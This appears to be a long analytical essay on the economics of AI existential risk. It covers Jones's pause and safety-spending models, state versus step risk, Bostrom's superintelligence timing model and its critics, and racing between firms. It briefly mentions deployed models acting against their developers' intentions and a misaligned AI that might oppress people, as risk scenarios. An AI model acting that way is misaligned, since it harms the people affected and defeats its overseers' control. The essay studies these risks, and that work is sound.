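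So far the hazard has been held constant. Jones notes that delaying AI may be best while safety research can still reduce the danger. Suppose that each year of delay cuts the hazard by about 10 percent, the economy grows at 2 percent a year in the meantime, η is 2 and δ is 2 percent. For the first six years, the AI remains too dangerous to be worth running. The best plan is to wait about 30 years, until the hazard has fallen to about 0.05 percent a year, and then run the AI for about 18 years. The total risk of extinction under this plan is about 1 percent.

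A two-year pause would not help this planner, who would still refuse to run the AI afterwards. Someone who judged a pause one year at a time would therefore miss the gain from a long one. If research cut the hazard by only 5 percent a year, the best pause would last about 50 years.

These long waits depend on leaving out the lives AI could save in the meantime, which Nick Bostrom's timing model includes. They also depend on research continuing to progress without more advanced models to study, and on nobody else running the AI first.

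### How much to spend on safety

If AI is coming anyway, the planner can still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the dollar values that American agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 5 percent of GDP a year.

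This is the most that eliminating the whole risk could be worth. To allow for research that works only partly, Jones assumes that spending a share s of GDP each year for T years changes the risk from p₀ to

p(s) = p₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(Ts)]

Here φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending a year's GDP would remove. Each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before.

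In Jones's main case, p₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and the danger arrives after ten years. A life is worth 180 years of consumption today, or about 120 after ten years of ageing and discounting. Pure time preference is about 1 percent a year, η is 2, and future generations are given no weight. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

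| Change to the main case | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable part | 7.2 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including an initial risk from 0 to 2 percent. The optimal spending on reducing this risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly runs where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

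But the main result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, while reducing the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the model appears to count ten years of spending as a benefit but only one year of it as a cost.

If the cost covers all ten years, the best spending in the main case is zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent. The best amount is 8.3 percent of GDP a year at an initial risk of 5 percent, and 15.8 percent at a risk of 10 percent. Those two risks match the median estimates of AI researchers. If those estimates are right and spending reduces the risk as effectively as Jones assumes, large budgets are still justified even when counting only the benefits to people alive today. Large budgets are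 not justified in most of the original simulations, where the risk was at most 2 percent.

Counting future generations makes more difference after this correction. In the main case, with an initial risk of 1 percent, counting one future generation raises the optimal level of spending from zero to about 2.7 percent of GDP a year.

The weakest input is the effectiveness of the money, which nobody has measured. Jones's other argument for large budgets doesn't depend on this input, but it proves less. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. This shows that countries will bear costs of that size, though Jones concedes there is little reason to think the amount was right.

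### State risk and step risk

Jones's planner accepts danger in exchange for growth, but faster growth could also reduce danger, depending on where the danger comes from. State risk builds up the longer people stay at a given level of technology. Each year with nuclear weapons, for example, brings another chance of war. Step risk comes from each advance, such as the first test of a new kind of AI, and doesn't depend on how fast people make the advance. Gan describes both kinds for AI. A model in use can act against its developers' intentions for as long as it runs, and training a stronger model creates something with unknown properties. Slowing down leaves the step risk unchanged and adds months of state risk. During a pause, there is no new step risk, but state risk continues to build up.

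In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start with state risk alone. Suppose technology is about to pass through three stages of ten years each, with yearly hazards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 percent, and the world is safe afterwards. Over the thirty years the hazards add up to 5 percent, which makes the chance of catastrophe 4.9 percent. Moving twice as fast halves the time spent in each stage and reduces the chance to 2.5 percent, even though the most dangerous stage arrives sooner.

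Stopping forever at the first stage would carry less accumulated danger than the normal path until year 50. After that it would carry more, and catastrophe would eventually be certain. A planner with a 40-year horizon would therefore choose to stop, while one with a 100-year horizon would choose to go on.

The argument for speeding up works only if later technology is safer. If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at any constant speed of advance, and speeding up doesn't help.

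### Why richer societies might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard can be expected to fall because people will give up more consumption for safety as they get richer. In their model, new technology always makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. A planner can reduce the danger by banning risky methods or paying for protection. The planner does nothing at first, so the hazard rises, but later gives up a growing share of consumption to bring it down. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

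Humanity's long-run survival also depends on whether η is above 1. If it is, the hazard falls fast enough to leave humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. If not, even the best policy eventually leads to catastrophe, because consumption remains too attractive.

Wealth also affects safety policy in much the same way as patience. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that making a society permanently richer by some proportion improves its safety policy about as much as cutting its discount rate on welfare by a similar proportion. A government that discounts the future heavily may therefore still choose strict safety policies once its citizens are rich.

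In their illustrative simulation, η is 1.5, growth is 2 percent, the discount rate on welfare is 2 percent, and today's hazard is 0.1 percent a year. With these values, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe of its own making. Jumping ten years ahead in technology removes the danger of those ten years and raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

That is a modest gain, and the jump would make survival less likely if it carried a one-time risk of more than about 1.1 percent. The argument would support AI that compressed ten years of progress into one only if that AI were safer than most surveyed researchers expect.

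The argument also requires all technologies to advance together, whereas AI companies speed up some much more than others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology adds danger while protective measures improve on a fixed timetable. Suppose the yearly hazard starts at 1 percent and, after t years, is 0.01 × (1 + t)^(k − 2), where k measures how fast the dangerous technology advances. If k is 0.5, the total chance of catastrophe is about 2 percent. If k is 1.5, catastrophe is certain eventually, because protection doesn't improve fast enough to prevent it.

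They reply that good policy would respond to the greater danger. But they accept that severe and lasting policy failures could overturn their conclusion, and they cite work arguing that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. The policy response could also come too late. In Gan's 18-month sprint, most of the danger falls in the last three months, before voters could become much richer or governments could turn new wealth into protection.

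The philosopher David Thorstad raised an earlier objection. *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains that Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft tied existential risk to consumption, although technology plausibly causes the most worrying risks. The 2024 version answers that criticism by making the hazard depend on technology, but it still assumes that sacrificing consumption can reduce the danger faster than new technology increases it. That is plausible for monitoring pandemics, but nobody knows whether it is true of controlling AI systems more capable than people.

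### The safest speed

With step risk, making the same advances sooner leaves the total danger unchanged if each advance carries a fixed danger, but raises it if hurrying makes each advance more dangerous. The table shows what happens when the same advances are made twice as fast and safety policy stays the same.

| Source of danger | Yearly hazard | Total danger |
|---|---|---|
| State risk | Unchanged | Halved |
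| Step risk, fixed for each advance | Doubled | Unchanged |
| Step risk, with a yearly hazard that rises with the square of speed | Quadrupled | Doubled |

If the planner responds to faster progress by spending more on safety, total risk may fall even in the last case. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, this can happen once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety. This response works best when a measure protects against many dangers at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, and less well when every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner present the result only as a possibility and say that the effect of speed on step risk remains ambiguous.

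Stopping forever avoids all future step risk but leaves the state risk in place. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. The paper adds that this rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the speed of experimentation. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes that passage and goes further, advising leaders to express caution "in steering and reinforcement, not in braking". That advice doesn't follow from the paper, because the safest growth rate can be above zero and still be far below the current one.

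A simple calculation shows how far below it could be. Let v be speed as a fraction of full speed, a the yearly state hazard, and b × v² the yearly step hazard. Covering ground that takes L years at full speed takes L/v years, so the total hazard is

H = L × (a/v + b × v)

This is lowest when v = √(a/b), the speed at which the two hazards are equal. Suppose that all the danger in Gan's sprint, which averages 92 percent a year, is step risk of this kind, and that state risk is 0.1 percent a year. The safest speed is about one thirtieth of full speed. At that speed, the 18-month sprint would take about 46 years, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 9 percent. If state risk were 1 percent a year, perhaps because dangerous models were already in use, the safest speed would be about a tenth of full speed. The transition would take about 14 years, with a 25 percent chance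 of catastrophe.

If the step hazard rose only in proportion to speed, slowing down would leave the total step risk unchanged, and the extra years would add state risk. The case for slowing AI to reduce danger therefore depends on whether people can use the added time to make each advance safer.

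## When to launch superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Waiting until it is safer to launch also means that more people die of diseases it might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs those deaths against the danger of launching too early. Bostrom, a philosopher, earlier wrote mostly about humanity's distant future, but his model in this paper includes only people who are alive now.

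### Launching now or never

The simplest version has two options. Without superintelligence, the average person lives another 40 years. After a successful launch, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it lengthens expected life when

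(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 percent. Bostrom compares the decision to that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, because the patient will die without the operation too. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

The 97 percent limit depends on the size of the gain and on the discount rate. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. If people discount later years of life at 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and the 40 years about 18, so the limit is 44 percent. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the limit is 61 percent. These rates reflect only pure time preference, because the model accounts for the chance of dying separately.

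Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year slightly less than the one before. In the middle setting, taken from health economics studies, doubling a life makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would need a 60 percent chance of survival to take the bet. This lowers the 97 percent limit only to about 93 percent, if we treat both lifespans as certain. But nobody has good evidence about how people would value their thousandth year.

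### How long to wait for safer systems

Suppose now that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Let p be the current risk of a launch and s the rate at which safety work reduces it. People die at a yearly rate of m₀ before a successful launch (1/40) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). Without discounting, waiting one more year has three effects, measured as fractions of the value of a successful launch:

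- The launch becomes safer, which is worth s × p.
- Some people die before the launch and lose their chance of benefiting, which costs m₀ × (1 − p).
- Everyone else has one more year of ordinary life first, which is worth 1/1,400, or m₁.

Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains no longer exceed the cost. This happens when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

If the risk starts at p₀, the best delay is

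t* = (1/s) × ln(p₀/p*)

or zero if the risk is already below p*. With pure time preference δ, the denominator of p* becomes m₀ + s + δ.

For example, if safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, s is 0.105 and p* is 18.6 percent. A launch that would carry a 50 percent risk today should wait 9.4 years. The table compares this date with two others.

| Launch after | People who die before it | Risk at launch | Expected remaining life |
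|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0% | 50% | 700 years |
| 9.4 years | 21% | 18.6% | 910 years |
| 30 years | 53% | 2% | 668 years |

Waiting 30 years nearly eliminates the danger, but more than half of the people now alive would die before the launch.

The next table uses results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to give the best delay for other risks and rates of progress. It assumes that life after the launch is longer but no better.

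| Risk today | Yearly cut in risk | No discounting | 1.5% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 3.0 years | 29.1 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 49.7 years | 75.8 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 14.9 years | 15.8 years |

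Without discounting, long delays are best only when the risk is high and safety work makes moderate or slow progress. If progress is fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, most people will die before waiting has reduced the risk much.

Surveyed AI researchers typically put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, and at those levels launching immediately is often the best choice. Without discounting, waiting is justified only if safety work cuts the risk by more than about 20 percent a year when it starts at 10 percent, or more than about 37 percent a year when it starts at 5 percent.

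These results exaggerate how many people die during a short wait. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. The model uses 2.5 percent because it gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying, instead of a low chance that rises with age. Suppose the death rate among people now alive starts at 0.75 percent and rises steadily to 1.2 percent after 15 years. In the example with a 50 percent risk and 10 percent yearly progress, the best delay becomes 15 to 16 years instead of 9.4. So even a planner who cares only about living people should probably wait longer than the delays in the paper's tables.

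### How discounting can delay a launch or hasten it

In the table above, a higher discount rate never brings the launch forward and often delays it, although impatient people might be expected to want superintelligence sooner. If life after the launch is no better than life now, the next few decades are much the same with or without it for anyone who survives them. The benefit is the extra centuries afterwards, which an impatient person values little. A failed launch would take away the decades that person values most.

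If superintelligence also makes life better, part of the benefit starts on the day of the launch, and impatient people dislike waiting for it. Let k be the quality of a year of life after the launch divided by its quality now. Bostrom's condition for the best date then becomes

p* = [m₀ + δ − (m₁ + δ)/k] / (m₀ + δ + s)

In the same example, the risk is 50 percent today, yearly progress is 10 percent and the discount rate is 3 percent. If life is no better after the launch, k is 1 and the numerator is 0.055 − 0.031, or 0.024. Dividing by 0.160 gives a p* of 15 percent, and the risk falls to that level after 11.3 years. If life is twice as good, the numerator is 0.055 − 0.015, or 0.040, so p* is 25 percent and the best delay is 6.7 years. The table extends the example to other discount rates.

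| Life after launch | 0% | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 7.7 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 6.0 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |

The formula implies that discounting hastens the launch when

k > 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/s

If safety improves by 10 percent a year, a higher discount rate shortens the best delay as long as superintelligence would make life more than 23 percent better. If safety improves by only 1 percent a year, life has to become more than about 3.4 times as good, because impatient people will wait a long time for small safety improvements when the alternative is a large risk of dying soon. At that rate, if launching immediately carries an 80 percent risk and life would become twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 3 percent lengthens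 the best delay from 21.9 to 27.1 years.

Better living conditions after the launch can justify only a limited risk, because people must survive the launch to enjoy them. Even if life afterward were infinitely good, a planner with a 3 percent discount rate and 10 percent yearly progress should wait until the risk fell to 34 percent.

A company's revenue from superintelligence, like the improvement in quality of life, starts at launch, so a high cost of capital gives the company a reason to hurry. A government that discounts its citizens' years of life at the same rate may have a reason to wait, depending on how much better it expects those years to be.

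### Advancing quickly, then pausing

Nobody can launch superintelligence yet, and safety work may not progress steadily. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time before the system exists and a pause between building it and releasing it widely. Researchers can learn more during the pause because they can test the system and use it in their work. The easiest improvements come first, so progress slows later in the pause.

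In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system already exists and the pause has four stages. The table shows these stages for a system with an initial risk of 50 percent. The table's fourth column gives p* at each stage, assuming that the discount rate is 3 percent and that life is twice as good after the launch.

| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly cut in risk | Wait while risk is above | Risk at the end |
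|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 months | 70% | 3% | 35% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 12% | 26% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% | 37% | 20% |
| Last | No limit | 2% | 53% | keeps falling |

The risk stays well above the threshold that justifies waiting through the first two stages. When the third stage begins, the risk is 26 percent, but progress is now so slow that waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above 37 percent. The best pause therefore lasts 1.3 years. Bostrom's full calculation, which also gives later years of life slightly less value, produces the same answer. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more.

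If safety work is faster once the system exists, it may also be best to build the system sooner and then pause before launching it, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally take ten years to build, and safety work during that time would cut a 50 percent risk by 5 percent a year. A planner who could choose any earlier date would build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

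This advice depends on rates of progress that Bostrom chose for illustration. It also assumes that building the system faster doesn't make it more dangerous at the start of the pause. If hurried development leaves more faults, as it would if step risk rises with speed, the planner could lose more safety during development than the pause restores. The strategy is also dangerous for anyone who rushes to the end and then finds they cannot stop.

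Events during the pause could change its best length. If ordinary medicine suddenly cut the death rate to the level expected after a launch, the best pause in the 50 percent case would increase from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3, the best pause would be 14.9 years. But near-superintelligent systems might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons. If the death rate doubled, the best pause for a system with a 20 percent risk would fall from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

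Bostrom also considers a planner who doesn't know how dangerous the system is and learns from tests. The planner starts by treating seven possible levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely. Each test fails with a probability equal to the system's current risk, so repeated passes are reassuring but don't distinguish well between a 10 and a 20 percent risk. In the scenario above, testing increases the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a similar scenario with faster progress in the third stage, testing shortens the wait by about two years and raises the average risk by 1.5 percentage points, because the planner can launch systems that look safe sooner. Testing raises expected welfare in both cases, provided the people in charge act on the results.

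Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy, but he warns that a badly designed pause could backfire. Development might move to secret military projects, or better chips and methods might accumulate and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

### Old and young, rich and poor

The best launch date for an individual can differ from the best date for the average person. In the undiscounted example with a 50 percent risk and 10 percent yearly progress, the same formula gives a best delay of about four months for someone who expects to live another ten years, but almost 13 years for someone who expects another sixty. People whose lives are bad now also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

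Many approaches to public policy give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since sick and old people cannot wait for a launch to become safer. The conclusion would change if people who reach about seventy were considered to have had a full life already. The young would then have the stronger claim, and an early launch threatens them most. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people may tire of old age only because it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

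These differences also make it hard to keep to a date. If healthy middle-aged people always make the decision, each new group of them may prefer to wait when the date arrives. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries about it more if a single company or international body controls the launch.

### Counting all future people

Someone who counts everyone who might ever live reaches a very different answer. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that the galaxies near ours could support about 10²³ people at a time, assuming ten billion around each star. Every second of delay in settling them would then lose more than ten trillion possible lives, which seems an overwhelming argument for speed.

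Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters far more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny fraction of what people could do with them, while extinction loses all of it. If the resources last a billion years and people use them at a steady rate, one percentage point of existential risk carries the same expected loss as a delay of 1 percent of that time, or ten million years. With several billion years available, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of well over ten million years.

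A long wait for a small reduction in risk is justified only if the discount rate is extremely close to zero. Suppose a launch has a 10 percent risk and waiting would reduce it to 9 percent. Someone who discounts welfare at 0.1 percent a year should wait at most about 11 years for that improvement. At 3 percent, the limit is about four months. A permanent hazard from other sources has the same effect as discounting.

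Waiting also leaves humanity exposed to those other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. Binder set out the resulting trade-off in a 2021 model, which Bostrom cites. Suppose the only goal is for humanity to survive and reach a safe future, and a successful launch would end all other existential risks. Let h be the background hazard and a(t) the chance that a launch in year t would succeed. The total chance of success is

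e^(−ht) × a(t)

Waiting increases this total as long as the yearly percentage growth in a(t) is greater than h. For example, if a year's work raises the chance of a successful launch from 90 to 91 percent, that is a proportional increase of about 1.1 percent, so the delay is worthwhile if the background hazard is lower than that per year. The best time to launch is when the two rates become equal.

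If safety work reduces the launch risk at a rate s, Binder's rule becomes

p* = h / (h + s)

This is almost the same as Bostrom's undiscounted formula for living people. The main difference is that living people face a 2.5 percent yearly chance of death in Bostrom's model, whereas humanity as a whole faces a much smaller chance of extinction. The table applies both formulas to a launch whose risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

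| Planner's concern | Yearly hazard while waiting | Risk at launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive | 2.5% | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| Humanity's survival | 1% | 8.7% | 17 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.01% | 0.1% | 59 years |

The gap is much wider if safety progress slows. In the four-stage pause, a planner for living people launches after 1.3 years, with a 26 percent risk. An observer who wants humanity to survive and estimates the background hazard at 0.1 percent a year would continue into the last stage and launch with a risk below 5 percent after about 78 years, by which time almost all of today's adults would be dead.

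Neither planner would normally support a permanent ban. If the background hazard never falls, extinction is eventually certain, so even a dangerous launch gives humanity a better chance of surviving than never launching. But if people can make the world safe by other means, future generations lose very little by waiting.

### A 97 percent chance, or 97 percent of people

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has attracted strong criticism, much of it about which outcomes are equally good in its model. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One critic used this to compare two options: a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, and a launch that would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the rest a life of 1,400 years. In the simplest model the two are exactly as good as each other, and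 both are better than 40 more years for everyone. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Yet to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the first is worse, because the survivors of the second could have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only which choice lengthens life expectancy and wasn't meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. Some people also object to unequal outcomes, which the lottery produces and the gamble on superintelligence doesn't.

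The first reply is fair, but the problem also affects the more detailed versions. With an initial risk of 50 percent and 5 percent yearly progress, the undiscounted timing model recommends launching when the risk is still 32 percent. The second reply is little help to whoever decides when to launch, since releasing a system that might kill everyone is also a deliberate act. The model is useful for showing what follows from maximising the lifespans of living people, but someone who rejects the certain deal has a good reason not to treat that as the only goal.

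### What people want besides a longer life

Living people also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom considers love for family members and thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want to save their parents. This covers only living relatives and leaves out people's hopes for unborn descendants and for humanity in general.

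Bostrom has answered that governments do little for people who might live centuries from now and spend far more on their present citizens. Critics point out that governments plan decades or centuries ahead on climate change and nuclear waste. Both observations are consistent with people caring somewhat about the future but much less than they care about themselves.

Even modest concern for later generations delays the best launch date considerably. The critic who devised the 97 percent deal also recalculated the model for people who would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for later generations. In the undiscounted example with a 50 percent risk and 10 percent yearly progress, they could wait 19.6 years to launch instead of 9.4. The risk of extinction at launch would fall from 18.6 to 6.3 percent, and people now alive could still expect to live about 819 more years. Life expectancy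 changes little between launch dates near the best one, so a date that is slightly worse for people now alive can be far better for everyone who comes later.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects more broadly that the model replaces people's actual preferences with a single-minded interest in their own well-being. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would reject the question as absurd. Overriding that answer because a calculation supposedly shows what is better for them would be paternalism with everyone's life at stake.

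Häggström also says that nobody should launch superintelligence without informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. In an online reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom pointed out that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the odds. This is a reason to do the calculation, but it leaves open who would consent on humanity's behalf. A vote would also have to decide between an early launch and a long wait, a choice in which people who are dying now have a strong interest.

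Häggström's last complaint concerns the paper's disclaimers. The paper leaves future generations for later work and doesn't support any specific policy, but its abstract and its surgery comparison read like an argument for moving fast. Häggström fears that AI executives will use the conclusion and ignore the qualifications. Bostrom accepts that people may quote the paper this way. He regards its viewpoint as one part of a more complicated moral view, worth studying separately, and not as the correct viewpoint overall. His earlier work separately studied the opposite viewpoint, which counts all future people. This defence is reasonable for a philosophy paper, but a government that relied on the paper alone would leave out future generations, and counting them could lengthen the best delay by decades.

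### The assumed medical gains

Raising the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years, which looks like the weakest part of the model, hardly changes the best launch date. If a successful launch ended death altogether, the best delay in the main example would fall only from 9.4 to 9.1 years. Once the added life is much longer than an ordinary one, the best date depends on the chance of living to receive it.

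If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, with no improvement in quality, the best delay would be 19.5 years without discounting and 21.5 years at a 3 percent discount rate. Anyone who doubts that AI will soon defeat ageing should therefore favour a longer wait than Bostrom's main tables show.

Critics also argue that Bostrom should have estimated how likely people are to live longer without superintelligence. Weaker AI systems might help researchers slow ageing, and some people hope that preserving their brains will let future doctors revive them. Bostrom agrees that progress in either field would make a longer wait better for living people, but notes that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone chooses brain preservation. He calculates the effect of a sudden fall in the death rate, but doesn't say how likely one is. If ordinary medicine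 has a good chance of adding decades to people's lives soon, the case for an early launch is considerably weaker, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

The model also allows only two results from a launch, a long good life or immediate death. Bostrom points out that a misaligned system might spare some or all people, which would make a higher risk of misalignment tolerable. Critics reply that survival could be worse than death if an AI, or a small group of people who controlled it, permanently oppressed everyone else. A planner who takes that possibility seriously should wait longer, because safety work would prevent something worse than the loss of 40 years.

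## How competition changes the value of patience

The planner in Bostrom's timing model can wait without losing the chance to launch, but a company usually can't, because a rival may launch first and take most of the customers. This threat shortens the company's horizon as a higher discount rate would, even if its leaders are patient.

### A rival as an addition to the discount rate

Suppose a firm could launch a system today and collect a prize worth B. If it waits t years, it collects the prize only if no rival has launched by then. The hazard rate of a rival's launch, h, adds to the firm's ordinary discount rate, r, just as a hazard of catastrophe does, so the expected present value of waiting is

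B × e^(−(r + h)t)

The hazards from several rivals add up, so a second rival as close as the first doubles h.

Amodei says the leading American companies are usually no more than a few months apart. Suppose a rival could launch at any moment and will take four months on average, so its launch rate h is 3 a year. If launching now carries a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the prize, and waiting would remove that risk, the firm should wait t years only if e^(−(r + h)t) is above 0.9, where r is the annual discount rate.

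| Discount rate | Longest wait without a rival | Longest wait with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 15 months | 12.5 days |
| 3% | 3.5 years | 12.7 days |
| 0.1% | 105 years | 12.8 days |

Without a rival, the most patient firm would wait a century longer than the least patient one, but with a rival it would wait only about eight hours longer. A patient firm cares about profits in later years, but it will earn them only if it wins the prize, so it hurries almost as much as an impatient firm.

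The example is extreme because the loser gets nothing. If the loser still received half the prize, and the rival's launch also carried a 10 percent risk, a firm discounting at 8.5 percent could wait a little over three weeks. Uncertainty about when the rival will launch matters even more, because a firm that knew its rival needed exactly four months could wait almost that long and lose only the ordinary interest.

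A government acting for everyone should not add h to its discount rate, because customers still benefit if another company launches an equally good system, whereas a catastrophe would destroy the benefit for everyone. The government should account separately for any extra danger from the rival's launch. But a government that treats a foreign company's success as a national loss will add h, and may then hurry as a firm would.

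### Two firms that can respond to each other

This calculation assumes that the rival's speed is fixed, but a rival might slow down if it saw the firm do so. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when firms that care only about profit would slow down in this way without government intervention.

In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability stays at a level safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard may increase as the firm gets further ahead of safety research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

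At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both firms race at full speed, profits grow at α − β. If both pace themselves to match safety research, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. When the hazard above the safe level is a constant λ, each firm's value in years of current profit is

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

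racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more to both firms if λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth from racing together. But if a leading firm expects its rival to race regardless, slowing to the speed of safety research means giving up profit growth of (1 − g)α to avoid the hazard for a while. It will keep racing unless λ is greater than (1 − g)α.

These two cutoffs create three regions. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit by 30 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers that profit by 25 percent, and safety research moves at half speed. The firms' choices are an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing only its own.

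| Hazard above the safe level | Condition | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% a year | λ < (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| 2.5% to 15% a year | Between the cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 15% a year | λ > (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

Between the cutoffs, the firms have a coordination problem. At a 5 percent hazard and a discount rate of 8.5 percent, each firm is worth 16.7 years of current profit if both pace and 11.8 if both race. But a firm that slows down alone gets only a short period of safety and loses its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival committed to racing earns 1.5 percent less than it would by racing immediately. The firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once either has raced.

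This middle region widens as β increases, so the more each firm's progress hurts the other, the more the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

Firms may accept a hazard that is too high for everyone else. At 2 percent a year, the firms in the example would race, even though the chance of disaster over ten years would be 18 percent. Jones's planner with logarithmic utility would refuse to run an AI with that hazard, even for 10 percent growth. The firms accept it because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to others.

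Pacing also becomes harder if capabilities are already far ahead of safety research. The danger in this model is a state risk, so existing systems remain dangerous during a pause. If safety research would take too long to catch up, the firms prefer to keep racing.

### What makes pacing easier

Higher danger favours pacing because the firms have more to lose from a race. Faster safety research also favours it because the firms then give up less growth by pacing. If safety research moved at nine tenths of full speed in the example, the cutoffs would fall from 2.5 and 15 percent to 0.5 and 3 percent. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as the firms.

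Patience helps only if the hazard rises as the firms get further ahead of safety research. Racing then brings extra profit early and its worst dangers later, and patient firms give those later dangers more weight. If the hazard is constant, neither cutoff depends on the discount rate, because racing involves the same trade-off between danger and growth at every date.

Fudenberg and Koh measure this with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race as valuable to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. Suppose the actual hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.3 percentage points with each year of racing, and everything else in the example stays the same. Pacing is possible if the effective hazard is at least 2.5 percent.

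| Discount rate | Effective hazard | Can the firms sustain pacing? |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4.0% | Yes |
| 8.5% | 3.3% | Yes |
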